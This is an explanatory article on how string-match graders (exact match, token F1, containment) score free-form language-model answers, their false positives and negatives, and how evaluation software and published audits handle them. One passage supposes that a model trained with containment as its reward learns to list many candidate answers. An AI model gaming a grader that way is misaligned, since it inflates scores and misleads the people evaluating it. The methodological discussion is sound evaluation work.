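# String-match grading of free-form answers from language models

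## How a string-match grader scores an answer

A string-match grader is a program that compares a language model's answer with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers stored in advance. It marks the answer correct if the two strings match under an agreed rule. The simplest version is one line of code. The program compares characters or words rather than their meaning, and researchers use it mostly for factual questions with short answers, such as names, dates or numbers.

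For each question, the benchmark stores a reference answer, called the gold answer, and often an alias list of other wordings that also count as correct. The model writes a free-form response, which can be anything from one word to several paragraphs. The grader compares the response with the stored strings, without using the question, and marks it correct or incorrect. The benchmark score is the share of responses marked correct.

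Take the question "In which English city was Judi Dench born?", with the gold answer "York" and, for now, no aliases. Four responses are enough to pull the common graders apart:

- "York"
- "Dame Judi Dench was born in York, England"
- "New York"
- "Yorkshire"

The first two are right. "New York" is a different city and "Yorkshire" is a county, so both are wrong.

### Normalisation

Most graders clean both strings before comparing them, so that a capital letter or a stray comma does not decide the mark. This is normalisation, and a common recipe goes like this:

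```
normalise(s):
    put s in lower case
    delete all punctuation
    delete the words "a", "an" and "the"
    squeeze runs of spaces into one space
```

The Python package llmp has a function that performs exactly these steps. They turn the long response into the eight words "dame judi dench was born in york england" and the gold answer into "york".

Cleaning the strings can remove characters that matter to the answer. Deleting punctuation turns "York-born" into "yorkborn" and "3.5" into "35", which makes the two numbers indistinguishable. "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" because the "A" is treated as an article, and "vitamin" also appears in any reply about vitamin C. The band name The The becomes an empty string, which is a substring of every string, so a grader that doesn't check for this would accept any response. The matching function in llmp guards against this by requiring that if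 either string is empty after cleaning, the other must be empty too.

Graders also differ in how many of the cleaning steps they use. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) defines two string graders that ignore case, and it mentions no other cleaning. If punctuation isn't removed, a response of "York." with a full stop is not identical to "York".

### Exact match, token F1 and containment

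Write $N(s)$ for the normalised form of a string $s$, $r$ for the response, and $A$ for the set that holds the gold answer and its aliases. Exact match (EM) accepts the response only if the whole of it equals one of the stored answers:

$$\mathrm{EM}(r, A) = 1 \text{ if } N(r) = N(a) \text{ for some } a \in A, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Containment is looser. It accepts the response if a stored answer appears anywhere inside it:

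$$\mathrm{Contain}(r, A) = 1 \text{ if } N(a) \text{ occurs in } N(r) \text{ for some } a \in A, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Papers and software also call this contains, includes, substring match or cover exact match.

Token F1 gives partial credit. Split both normalised strings into words and let $c$ be the number of words they share, with repeats counted only as often as they occur in both. Precision is $c$ divided by the number of words in the response, and recall is $c$ divided by the number of words in the gold answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

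$$F_1(r, a) = \frac{2c}{|r| + |a|},$$

where $|r|$ and $|a|$ are the two lengths in words. With several stored answers, the usual practice is to keep the highest value.

The table below shows how each grader scores the four responses. The last two columns show two versions of containment, a raw one that searches for the characters "york" anywhere and a whole-word one that requires "york" to be a separate word.

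| Response | Right? | EM | Token F1 | Raw containment | Whole-word containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dame Judi Dench was born in York, England | yes | 0 | 2/9 | 1 | 1 |
| New York | no | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Yorkshire | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the F1 column, the wrong answer "New York" scores well above the correct full sentence. Both share one word with the gold answer, but the sentence and the gold answer have nine words in total, which gives 2/9, while "New York" and the gold answer have three, which gives 2/3. No pass threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to accept the sentence also accepts "New York".

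F1 penalizes longer responses. Against a one-word gold answer, a response of $n$ words that includes the answer scores $2/(n+1)$, whatever the other words are. "York, England" therefore only ties with "New York", at 2/3. Adding "York, England" to the alias list raises the full sentence's score to 0.4, which is still below the score for "New York". F1 makes more sense when every response is a short phrase, and evaluation software presents it in roughly that way. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes an F1 scorer. *Scorers*, UK AISI's guide to Inspect's built-in graders, recommends it for short free-text answers such as those in extractive question answering, where a system copies its answer out of a passage.

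### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false negative is a right answer that it marks wrong. In the table, EM makes one false negative (the full sentence) and no false positives. Whole-word containment makes one false positive ("New York"), and raw containment makes two false positives.

If $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of each error over $N$ questions, then

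$$\text{reported accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = \frac{FP - FN}{N}.$$

If the four responses are treated as a benchmark, the true accuracy is 50%, but EM gives 25%, whole-word containment 75% and raw containment 100%. The formula also means that the two errors can cancel, so a grader may produce nearly the right overall score while misgrading many individual answers. A score close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that the grader is reliable.

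With the same normalisation and alias list, whole-word containment accepts every answer that EM accepts, and raw containment accepts every answer that whole-word containment accepts. Moving from EM to containment can therefore never lower a model's score. It removes some false negatives but adds false positives, and how many of each depends on the questions and on how the model writes. Under containment, unlike EM, a response that includes the gold answer is still marked correct if more text is added after it.

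### Substrings and whole words

Most programming languages offer raw substring search by default, and it ignores word boundaries. The reply "Yorkshire" therefore passes when the gold answer is "York". Short gold answers are the most prone to this error. If the gold answer is "no", the reply "I don't know" passes because "know" contains "no". If the gold answer is "7", any reply that mentions 1974 passes.

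A simple fix is to put a space at each end of both normalised strings before searching:

```
whole_word(r, a):
    return (" " + normalise(a) + " ") in (" " + normalise(r) + " ")
```

Matching only whole words rejects "Yorkshire" and "I don't know", but it causes some false negatives because normalisation has already joined certain words together. "She is York-born" becomes "she is yorkborn", and "York's" in "York's most famous actress" becomes "yorks", so neither matches. A grader that checks word boundaries before deleting punctuation avoids both errors. Chinese and Japanese need more work because they don't put spaces between words.

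Neither version does anything about "New York". "York" really is a whole word there, and the mistake lies in the word next to it.

### Any alias, or every part

EM can require more aliases than containment. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, give the example of Lionel Messi, whom a model may also call "Lionel Andrés Messi", "Messi" or "Leo Messi". If "Lionel Messi" is the only stored answer, EM rejects the other three names, so each would have to be added as an alias. Under containment, the alias "Messi" alone matches all four.

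Containment allows extra words around the answer, but it depends on the alias list as much as EM does to recognize a different wording of the answer itself. In the same example, with only "Lionel Messi" on the list, containment also rejects the three variants. It rejects even "Lionel Andrés Messi" because the middle name splits the string. A gold answer that is longer than necessary causes the same problem. If the benchmark stored "York, England" with no alias, containment would reject the response "York".

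Matching any alias is the right rule when the stored strings are alternatives. Some questions have an answer in several parts, though, and then the grader has to find all of them. Suppose the question asks for the city and the year of Judi Dench's birth, York and 1934. The correct test is an "and" over the parts with an "or" over the aliases of each part:

```
all_parts(r, parts):
    return every part in parts has some alias that occurs in r
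```

If the benchmark's makers put "York" and "1934" in one flat list and the grader accepts any match, the response "She was born in London in 1934" gets full marks. Another variant gives partial credit equal to the fraction of parts found, which is one half here.

Evaluation tools often let the user choose whether an answer must contain every listed phrase or only one. Phoenix, an evaluation tool from Arize, has a check that takes a comma-separated list of acceptable phrases, with a "Require all" option. Commas are a poor separator for place names, which often contain commas themselves. If someone enters "York, England", the check treats it as two phrases, so with the option off, "London, England" passes because it contains "England".

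### Why long replies moved evaluators away from exact match

Exact match (EM) suits systems that produce a bare answer. Evaluators relied on it for years in open question answering, where a system answers general factual questions without being given the relevant passage. It doesn't suit chat models, because they answer in sentences. A grader can instead search the longer reply for the answer. This method is older than chat models; the TREC question-answering contests matched replies against hand-written answer patterns.

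Wang and colleagues collected answers from four language models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat) and from a pipeline that retrieves passages and passes them to a trained reader called Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). One of their questions asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, and the gold answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". FiD returned "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Bing Chat replied that the story takes place in Tulsa, Oklahoma in the 1960s and that the greasers live on the poorer East Side of town. Human annotators marked both answers correct. Exact match (EM) would pass FiD's answer but fail Bing Chat's, only because of the extra words.

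The paper uses two graders. It keeps EM for FiD, following earlier work, and uses containment for the four language models. The stated reason is that EM does not apply to long answers. Both sets of scores appear under the single heading of lexical matching. This was a sensible way to handle long answers, but it means that the FiD score in that column comes from a stricter test than the other scores.

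Thakur and colleagues similarly argue that string graders already tend to reject right answers, and that the wordiness of chat models makes this worse. They scored the same responses with both EM and containment. Their prompts showed each model five example questions with answers and told the chat models to reply just as briefly, which made the test fairly favorable to EM.

The two studies use Natural Questions, whose questions reflect what people look up, and TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia and quiz-league websites. Wang and colleagues drew 3,610 questions from the first and 2,000 from the second, then discarded some whose answers had changed over time or were plainly wrong. Thakur and colleagues used 400 questions from TriviaQA, which suits containment well because it lists short reference answers for each question. Neither dataset requires a particular grader. One paper used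 EM for one system and containment for another on the same Natural Questions items, so a report of "accuracy on Natural Questions" is incomplete unless it names the string test.

### What the software does

The terms defined above can refer to different tests in different software packages, and the default settings matter more than one might expect.

Inspect's containment grader, `includes()`, converts the response and the target to lower case and checks whether the response contains the target, according to the source code reproduced in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. It doesn't check for word boundaries or remove punctuation. All four Judi Dench responses pass, including "Yorkshire", but a response of "1000" fails against a target of "1,000".

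By default, Inspect's `match()` checks whether the response *ends* with the target. In the running example, it rejects the correct answer "Dame Judi Dench was born in York, England" because it ends with "England", and accepts the wrong answer "New York" because it ends with "York". The default is reasonable if the prompt tells the model to put its answer last, but risky otherwise. Other settings check whether the target appears at the beginning of the response, appears anywhere in it, or matches all of it. Inspect also has an `exact()` grader, which normalises both strings and is EM in the ordinary sense.

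`match()` has a numeric mode that strips currency signs, thousands separators and formatting marks before comparing, so "1,000" matches "1000". It leaves the percent sign in place. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* explains that "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6, and recommends listing both "60" and "60%" as targets if both should count.

OpenAI's open-source evaluation framework, Evals, stores the gold answer under the key "ideal". According to the build guide, of which Spice AI hosts a copy, this can be one string or a list of strings, so it can include aliases. Tessl's *openai evals* says the `Includes` template requires the model's completion to contain the ideal text. `FuzzyMatch` normalises both strings and accepts the response if either contains the other. The function in llmp that guards against empty strings uses the same two-way test.

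The second direction handles gold answers that are too long. With a gold answer of "York, England", the response "York" now passes, but so do "England" and the single letter "y". Two-way matching is safe only if something else ensures that responses are not fragments.

OpenAI also offered string graders on its hosted platform, for evaluation and for fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *Graders*, `eq` tests whether two strings are equal, `like` tests whether the response contains the reference, and `ilike` does the same but ignores case. Switching from EM to containment therefore means changing one word in the configuration file. The guide recommends such checks for simple pass-or-fail answers, such as the name of a city. OpenAI has since deprecated these graders, and *Working with evals* gave 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the evaluation platform.

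LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source package from the research group EleutherAI, instead passes each response through a chain of filters before scoring it, as LM Evaluation Harness' *Filters* describes. A filter might lowercase the text or use a regular expression (a search pattern) to extract whatever follows "The answer is". The metric then compares what is left with the gold answer. The table of built-in metrics in LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* includes `exact_match`, which can ignore case, punctuation or chosen patterns, but no containment metric. Users who want one have to supply a Python function or use a metric from elsewhere.

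In the harness, `exact_match` often means EM on an extracted fragment rather than on the whole response. One pattern in the documentation captures the single word after "The answer is". When the correct answer is York, "The answer is York" passes with this filter, but the full sentence about Dame Judi fails because it lacks that phrase. "The answer is New York" yields "New" and fails. That mark is correct here, but the filter would also fail the same response if the correct answer were New York. The harness can run several filter chains over one set of responses and report a separate score for each, so checking how much a result depends on the string test does not require rerunning the model.

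Inspect also lets evaluators chain graders in order of cost. Its `cascade()` function might try a string match first and, only if that fails, call a reference-based judge, a language model that compares the response with the gold answer. UK AISI says users must make sure that the cheaper graders don't produce false positives. EM comes close to meeting this condition, but containment does not. With `includes()` as the first stage, the full sentence passes without a call to the judge, but so does "New York", an error the judge might have caught.

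## The case for checking whether the gold answer appears

Checking for containment takes very little compute, so evaluators can grade every answer they collect. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which trains models to answer factual questions, used substring matching on four benchmarks with a total of 40,147 questions. It graded 481,764 answers from six models, each tested before and after training. A language-model judge scored only 900 answers from those benchmarks.

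Anthropic's guide to building test cases recommends many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few questions graded by hand. It describes code-based checks, including whether a key phrase occurs in the output, as the fastest and most reliable way to grade, though lacking in nuance. More questions reduce sampling error. For a model that gets half its answers right, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 percentage points with 300 questions and 0.5 points with 40,147. However, more questions don't reduce the grader's bias. If the grader is off by two points overall, that bias exceeds the sampling margin once the benchmark has more than about 2,400 questions.

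The check is also deterministic. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists string checks as objective, reproducible and easy to debug, and model-based graders as non-deterministic, more expensive and in need of calibration against human graders. Anyone who has the stored responses and the alias list can recompute every mark years later. If a mark looks wrong, they can see which string matched, fix the alias list and regrade everything in seconds. When a model does the grading, its provider can update or withdraw it, and then nobody can reproduce the old marks. OpenAI's hosted string graders also had a shutdown date, but their users can rewrite the rule in one line.

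Different laboratories get identical marks only if they run the same string test on the same aliases, and using the same metric name doesn't guarantee that they do. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports "normalized string exact match", but its rule also accepts a substring match.

### When the check is valid

Checking whether a response contains a stored answer string grades every response correctly if every right answer contains such a string and no wrong answer does. Whether right answers match depends on the alias list, but preventing wrong answers from matching takes more than that list.

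An answer must have few aliases, or the benchmark must list them all, because the grader rejects any wording that isn't listed. Even an objective answer can have many wordings. Anthropic gives a company's third-quarter revenue as a case where exact match works, but a model could write the same figure as "$4.2 billion", "4,200 million dollars" or "$4.2bn". *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, rejects string matching partly for this reason. Its answers include counts, dates, currency values, ranked lists and refusals.

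Checking whether the gold answer appears is reliable only when the response commits to one answer. The check ignores how the gold answer is used, so a response passes even if it lists that answer among several candidates or mentions it only to reject it.

The gold string must be distinctive, or it will turn up by accident. If a wrong reply mentions $k$ unrelated items and each has probability $q$ of matching the gold answer, the chance of at least one match is

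$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If the gold answer is a single digit and the reply contains ten random digits, the chance of a false match is about 65%. With a random seven-digit gold answer and ten random seven-digit numbers in the reply, it is about one in a million. To limit false matches on short strings, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) allows a substring match only when the contained string has more than three characters. This rule stops "no" from matching inside "know", but "York" has four characters and still matches "New York".

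The gold answer should not appear in the question, or in any text supplied with it, because the model might just repeat it. If the question is "Oklahoma City is the capital of which US state?", a model that replies "Oklahoma City is the capital of Texas" passes even a whole-word check, because the gold answer is part of the city's name. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) found that the failures of its title matcher were not random, and that some occurred where the gold title was part of the subject's name. GPT-4.1 gave the verdicts in that audit, and no human scored the same items. Supplied passages carry the same risk, since a model can copy a paragraph that includes the answer without identifying it as the answer.

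Finally, the response should be short, because each extra sentence raises $k$ and lets the model hedge more. Evaluators often enforce brevity in the grader as well as in the prompt. Pagadala and colleagues read only the last line that begins "Exact answer:" and mark the response wrong if that line is missing. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* searches only the first answer sentence on its four short-answer datasets. It uses a language-model judge for a fifth dataset, whose reference answers are free-form business insights.

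*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) instead caps the extra text. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, it accepts a response that contains the gold answer with at most three extra tokens. It also accepts a normalised match to the gold answer or an alias, or a token F1 of at least 0.8. The cap rejects long responses but can still accept a wrong name. If the gold answer is "York", "Dame Judi Dench was born in York, England" fails because it has seven extra words, while "New York" passes because it has only one.

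Before running any model, an evaluator can check the aliases, how distinctive the gold strings are, and whether they overlap with the questions. A quick test is to grade each question as if it were a response, do the same with "I don't know", and repair every item where either is marked correct. Whether responses are brief and commit to an answer depends on the model and the prompt, so someone has to read them.

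### Invented targets

Long-context retrieval tests are close to the ideal case for this check. The tester hides a made-up fact, such as "the access code for the archive is QX7-40918", in a long document and asks the model for the code. A random code has no alternative names, and a model can't know it from training or guess it. The question also calls for a short reply with one answer. The gold string has to be in the supplied text, but the test measures whether the model can find and copy it.

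Such a test can still go wrong. If the document contains several codes and the model lists them all, containment gives it full marks even though it failed to choose one. Formatting differences can also make a correct answer fail. If normalisation deletes hyphens but keeps spaces, "QX7-40918" becomes "qx740918", which doesn't match a reply of "QX7 40918".

With targets like these, evaluators may not need containment. *Measurement Under Selection* includes a test that asks Claude Haiku 4.5 to return a requested renewal code and grades the answers by exact match. Exact match rejects few right answers if the target has one spelling and the prompt keeps replies short. Tests that go beyond retrieval need another grading method. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), which covers reasoning and hallucination as well as literal extraction, uses a language-model judge.

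### An audit with no errors

The clearest evidence for containment comes from Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*. They graded factual answers by substring matching, then checked a random sample of 200 marks by hand and found no errors. They had prompted the models to give short, exact answers, and the models returned only the entity that answered the question. The sample contained no negated gold answers and no valid aliases that the grader had missed. Wrong answers tended to name a completely different entity. For Judi Dench's birthplace, for example, the right response was "York" and the wrong one was "Birmingham", which any of the string graders can distinguish.

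Zero errors in a sample doesn't mean an error rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of drawing 200 answers at random and finding no errors is $(1-p)^{200}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149.$$

The audit therefore rules out error rates above about 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size) at the 95% level. Since the gap between reported and true accuracy can't exceed the total error rate, the benchmark score is also within about 1.5 points of the true one.

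The bound applies to the whole pool that Fastowski and colleagues sampled, and parts of that pool could have higher error rates. A model that supplied a tenth of the answers would contribute about 20 to the sample, and zero errors in 20 only rules out error rates above 14%. The bound on false positives is also weaker, because only wrong answers can produce them. If 50 of the 200 answers were wrong, the audit would only rule out false-positive rates above about 6% among wrong answers.

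The audit's larger limit is its prompt, which instructed models to answer with the entity alone. This removed most of the responses that cause trouble, so the sample had little chance of showing how containment handles them. The 1.5% bound no longer applies if another evaluator asks the same models to explain their answers. The audit supports using containment together with an instruction to give only the entity.

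### Other audits

Other papers have found containment checks less accurate. *BARREL* (2025), which trains reasoning models to recognize the limits of their knowledge, compared two graders with human labels on 100 answers from three datasets. String matching and a judge based on GPT-3.5-Turbo were each 88% accurate, and the paper adopted string matching as its main metric on this evidence. With only 100 answers, the 95% interval for each grader runs from about 80% to 93%, so their true accuracies could differ. The graders could also have made different mistakes, disagreeing on as many as 24 answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo was an old model by 2025, so matching its accuracy is a low bar. Still, 12 errors in 100 is much worse than none in 200, and an evaluator can't assume the better figure without checking.

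In *Beyond Math and Code*, the 900 judged answers came from three versions of one small Llama model, each answering the same 300 questions. Substring matching accepted 126, 141 and 157 answers, while the judge accepted 132, 142 and 163. The totals differ by at most two percentage points, and substring matching accepted fewer answers each time. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections may have partly cancelled out in these totals, and the judge was a language model rather than a person.

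Auditing answers on which two graders disagree is more efficient than auditing a random sample, because most answers in a random sample are easy to grade. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark of when further searching helps an AI agent, uses containment to check how sensitive its results are to the grading rule. Its audit included 15 answers that contained a stored answer but failed exact match. Two AI panels each judged ten of them equivalent to the reference and left five unresolved. Accepting those ten was probably correct, but containment may also have credited up to five wrong answers.

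String matching can also help select answers for human review. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled 200 answers that its pipeline had already graded and used string matching to flag suspicious ones, but never treated a match as ground truth. People then reviewed all 34 flagged answers and ten of the others. The pipeline had graded those ten correctly, but zero errors in ten only rules out error rates above about 26% among the unflagged answers.

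A grader can also require both a string match and a judge's approval, as *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) does on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from several documents. The judge can then remove false positives, but it can't restore a right answer that the string check has rejected. This method therefore works better when the benchmark has thorough lists of aliases, the alternative forms of each answer that count as correct.

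### A preregistered matcher

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) is an example of careful string matching when the conditions for it don't all hold. Tran studies what makes a model change its answer when a user replies to it. In some cases the user's message contains the gold answer, so a model can repeat the gold string without accepting it.

Tran specified the main scorer in a preregistration, a dated plan written before the models generated any answers. That prevents a researcher from trying several graders and keeping the one with the best results. The scorer normalises the model's answer and the gold answer, then accepts the model's answer if the two match exactly or if one contains the other as whole words. Tran acknowledges that this credits answers that mention the gold answer but reject it. The problem is serious in long answers like Mistral-7B's, so a language model read those in full.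 For the other models, a search pattern screened the answers for negation.

A second preregistration added a language-model judge that scored every answer. The judge did not meet the validation standard that Tran had set in advance, so the string matcher stayed primary and the paper reports the other scores beside it. Two people also labelled 300 answers without seeing the existing marks. They agreed on 253 of the 272 answers where both gave a clear label, or 93%. Their disagreements show that even human labels leave some doubt, but they don't measure how well the matcher agrees with people.

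Reading Mistral's answers in full changed the results a great deal. The table shows the share of 139 questions, all of which the model had answered wrongly twice, that each scorer counted as corrected after a further message.

| What the message contained | Whole-word matcher | Read by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The gold answer, stated plainly | 72% | 55% |
| The gold answer, presented as a retrieved note | 71% | 25% |
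| A retrieved sentence that includes the gold answer | 76% | 63% |
| A retrieved sentence that lacks it | 2% | 6% |

The matcher overstated the repair rate whenever the message contained the gold answer, once by 46 points, and slightly understated it otherwise. This illustrates the condition about supplied context, since the matcher and the model stayed the same and only the message changed.

The choice of scorer also affected a preregistered verdict. Tran had decided that repairing at least 15% of persistent errors with a message that contained no answer would count against the claim that such messages hardly ever repair them. For Llama-3-8B, one such message repaired 15 of 160 errors according to the matcher, or 9.4%. Tran then rescored the answers with the judge, using a language model's reading where the judge and the matcher disagreed. The count rose to 24, exactly 15%, but nine of those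 answers had already been right before the message under the new labels. When Tran also used the new labels to select the starting errors, the rate was 15 of 149, or 10.1%. A researcher who changes graders therefore has to regrade every stage of an experiment, including question selection.

Formatting caused some of the trouble. Llama-3-8B didn't stop at the end of its turn, and stray header text ran into its answers, so a whole-word search missed them. Tran scored only the text before the first stray header, which changed 9–19% of Llama's grades on the second turn. Tran also dropped the PopQA dataset because matching and format failures gave several models a score of zero.

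### Measuring a known error

Containment's defenders can concede that it is crude and reply that its error is stable, so anyone can measure it. Suppose an audit shows that the grader accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and misses a fraction $m$ of right ones. If the true accuracy is $t$, the reported accuracy is $t(1-m) + (1-t)f$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\text{reported accuracy} - f}{1 - f - m}.$$

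With a reported accuracy of 70%, $f = 5\%$ and $m = 10\%$, the true figure is about 76%.

A fixed rule also lets researchers measure the effect of one design choice at a time. *Beyond Math and Code* originally accepted a response if it contained the gold answer or if the gold answer contained it, so a fragment of the gold answer could pass. The paper rescored stored answers to 35,821 questions from three versions of the model with the second kind of match turned off, without running the models again. Average accuracy fell by 1.48, 1.24 and 0.31 points.

 

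The matching rule stays the same, but its error rate also depends on the responses it grades. Tran's matcher went from 46 points too high to 4 points too low on one model when only the message changed, so using $f$ and $m$ from one condition to correct the score in the other would have left it badly wrong. An evaluator has to audit containment again for each new model or prompt. A judge needs the same audits, plus another whenever its provider updates the judge model.

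## Wrong answers that contain the gold answer

Wang and colleagues sorted grading mistakes on Natural Questions by hand and concluded that containment seldom accepts a wrong answer. When it does, the response usually includes the gold answer but its overall meaning doesn't support it. (The paper's sentence has "correct" and "wrong" the wrong way round, but the explanation after it fits only this reading.)

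The invented responses below are about Judi Dench's birthplace. Each contains the gold answer "York" as a whole word but has something wrong with it.

| What goes wrong | Response |
|---|---|
| The gold string is part of a longer name | New York |
| The response repeats the question | You asked whether it was York or Leeds. It was Leeds |
| The response denies the gold answer | Leeds, not York |
| The response lists several candidates | York, Leeds or Sheffield |
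| The gold name appears in another role | Leeds, a short drive from York |
| The response changes its answer | York. Sorry, I meant Leeds |
| The reasoning considers the gold answer and drops it | Perhaps York? No, her parents lived in Leeds. Final answer: Leeds |
| The response adds a false claim | York, the capital of Scotland |

### What raises the risk

Besides long responses and common gold strings, a small number of possible answers raises the risk. Suppose a question has $K$ equally likely answers, and a model that knows nothing names $m$ different ones. The probability that containment accepts the response is

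$$\frac{m}{K}.$$

On a question about which of six rooms an object is in, a response that guesses three rooms passes half the time, and one that names all six always passes. Three guesses at a painter's name would almost never pass, because there are far more possible answers. A model trained with containment as the reward can learn to list many candidates, since naming another one never lowers its score.

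Yes/no questions are the extreme case, because a response that includes both words passes whichever one is the gold answer. Whole-word matching doesn't help much because "no" is itself a common word. For example, "There is no doubt that she was" passes when the gold answer is "no". Checking only the first word is a simple fix, but "No doubt she was" still passes.

Small numbers also cause false matches because they appear in dates, list numbering and the model's working. If a model counts "one, two, three, four" and concludes that there are four apples, a string-match grader marks the response correct even if the right answer is one, two or three.

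Some gold strings match ordinary words only after normalisation. Lowercasing turns the month "May" into the verb "may". Lowercasing "U.S." and deleting its full stops gives "us", so "Let us consider the options" matches the gold answer "U.S."

### Longer names and repeated questions

If the gold answer is "York", whole-word matching rejects "Yorkshire" but accepts "New York". An evaluator can prevent this by listing longer names such as "New York" and deleting them from the response before searching for the gold string. This works only for names on the list. A gazetteer supplies many place names, but surnames are harder because a name like "Ford" appears in "Harrison Ford" and in the names of thousands of other people.

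When a model repeats the question in its answer, the grader can delete any sentence that copies the question word for word, but this misses paraphrases such as "You asked whether it was York or Leeds". An either-or question always includes the gold answer, so removing questions that contain the gold answer would remove every either-or question. For these questions, it is better to ask for a one-word answer and use exact match.

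Text copied from a supplied document is harder to remove because a correct answer may also quote the document. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the scorers used for its results and warns that evaluators must audit its long-context matchers for substring and placement biases.

### Negation

Tran gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which containment accepts when the gold answer is Edward Hopper. The cheapest repair is to look for a negative word just before the gold string:

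```
negated(r, a):
    return "not", "never", "isn't" or "wasn't" occurs
           within three words before a in r
```

The filter catches "Leeds, not York", but misses "People often say York, but that's a myth", where the denial comes after the gold string. It also rejects the correct answer "not Leeds but York". Searching the words after the gold string as well would catch more denials, but would also reject "York, not Leeds". If normalisation deletes apostrophes before the filter runs, a search for "isn't" finds nothing, because the response now contains "isnt".

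A negation filter is therefore more useful for choosing responses to read than for marking them wrong. Tran used one this way for most models. For Mistral-7B, a language model read the answers in full, which reduced the number of errors that Mistral-7B appeared to correct in one TriviaQA condition from 49 to 39.

### Lists of candidates and the TREC-8 rule

Human assessors faced this problem before chat models existed. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) describes the question-answering track at TREC-8, the 1999 Text REtrieval Conference, as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. The track's assessors marked a list of names wrong even if it included the right one. The rule is sensible because someone who asks where Judi Dench was born and receives "York, Leeds or Sheffield" still doesn't know which city is right.

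Containment can't apply this rule because it only checks for the gold answer or one of its aliases. "York, England" and "York, Leeds" have the same form, a gold string followed by a comma and another place name. Accepting the first and rejecting the second requires knowing that York is in England, while Leeds is a competing answer. A grader also has to recognize when a response mentions several candidates but clearly chooses one.

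A grader also cannot simply look up what the assessors decided. In document retrieval, each document has an identifier, so a program can reuse an old judgement whenever a new system returns the same document. Voorhees and Tice point out that question answering has no equivalent. A new system may word its response in a way that no assessor has seen. The TREC-8 assessors sometimes disagreed about whether a response answered the question, so even the rule they applied left room for judgement.

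Instructions for language-model judges now include versions of the TREC-8 rule, but they differ on what counts as hedging. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), which studies when models should use external tools, tells its judge to give no credit to a response that is hedged or offers several answers without identifying the correct one. The grading prompt in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) also fails conflicting answers, but it allows uncertainty if the response includes the correct answer. "York, Leeds or Sheffield" would fail under both prompts, while "Probably York, but I'm not certain" would fail only under the first. Containment accepts the "Probably York" response, which is an error only if the evaluator wanted the first rule.

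### Rejecting responses that name a rival

A string grader can approximate the TREC-8 rule if the evaluator can list every possible answer in advance. Let $C$ be that closed set and $a$ the gold answer. The grader accepts a response $r$ only if the gold answer is the one candidate it contains:

$$\mathrm{accept}(r) = 1 \text{ if } \{c \in C : c \text{ occurs in } r\} = \{a\}, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

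With the cities of England as $C$, this rejects six of the eight responses in the table above, including the denial and the changed answer, without analyzing grammar. It still accepts "New York" and "York, the capital of Scotland", and it rejects the correct response "York, not Leeds".

*GEB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on recognizing abstract structures, uses a related rule in one of its studies. The rule requires a complete answer in a fixed format and gives no credit for conflicting answers or for options mentioned only incidentally. This is stricter than searching free text, because the response must also put its answer in the right place.

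The rival rule works well for questions about simulated worlds, because the program that generates the questions also determines the possible answers. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) hides short facts such as "Mary traveled to the office" inside long books and asks questions such as "Where is Mary?" An evaluator can take the list of locations from the simulation.

One of their examples also shows how the rule can fail. Mary picks up some milk and then travels to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. If she picked it up in the kitchen, the response "Mary took the milk from the kitchen to the hallway" is right, but the rule rejects it because it names two rooms. A prompt that asks for only the room avoids most of these errors.

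The grader should not count a candidate as a rival if it appears in the question, because a good response may well repeat it. For example, a response to "Where was the milk before the hallway?" may mention "hallway". This exemption doesn't work for either-or questions, which contain both the gold answer and its rival. For BABILong tasks whose answers are lists or sets, the response should contain every member of the gold set and no other candidate.

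Outside closed worlds, the set $C$ is often too large or too vague to list. An evaluator could use software that recognizes names of people and places, but it would also flag harmless ones. In "Judi Dench was born in York, where her father Reginald worked as a doctor", neither person's name is an alternative answer to "York". The grader could compare only names of the same type as the answer, but it would still reject correct answers that mention another city in their explanation.

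### The right name in the wrong role

Wang and colleagues give the question "Who was the first chief minister of West Bengal?", whose gold answer is Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. One model answered Bidhan Chandra Roy, which containment would reject because the response doesn't include Ghosh's name. If the model had added "who took over from Prafulla Chandra Ghosh", containment would have accepted the response, although its answer would still have been Roy.

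Questions about contests and successions are especially prone to this error because a full answer often names both parties. If a question asks who won the 2010 men's football World Cup final and the gold answer is "Spain", containment accepts both "Spain beat the Netherlands" and the incorrect "The Netherlands beat Spain". Token F1, like any grader that ignores word order, gives both responses the same score because they contain the same words. The rival rule rejects both, including the correct one.

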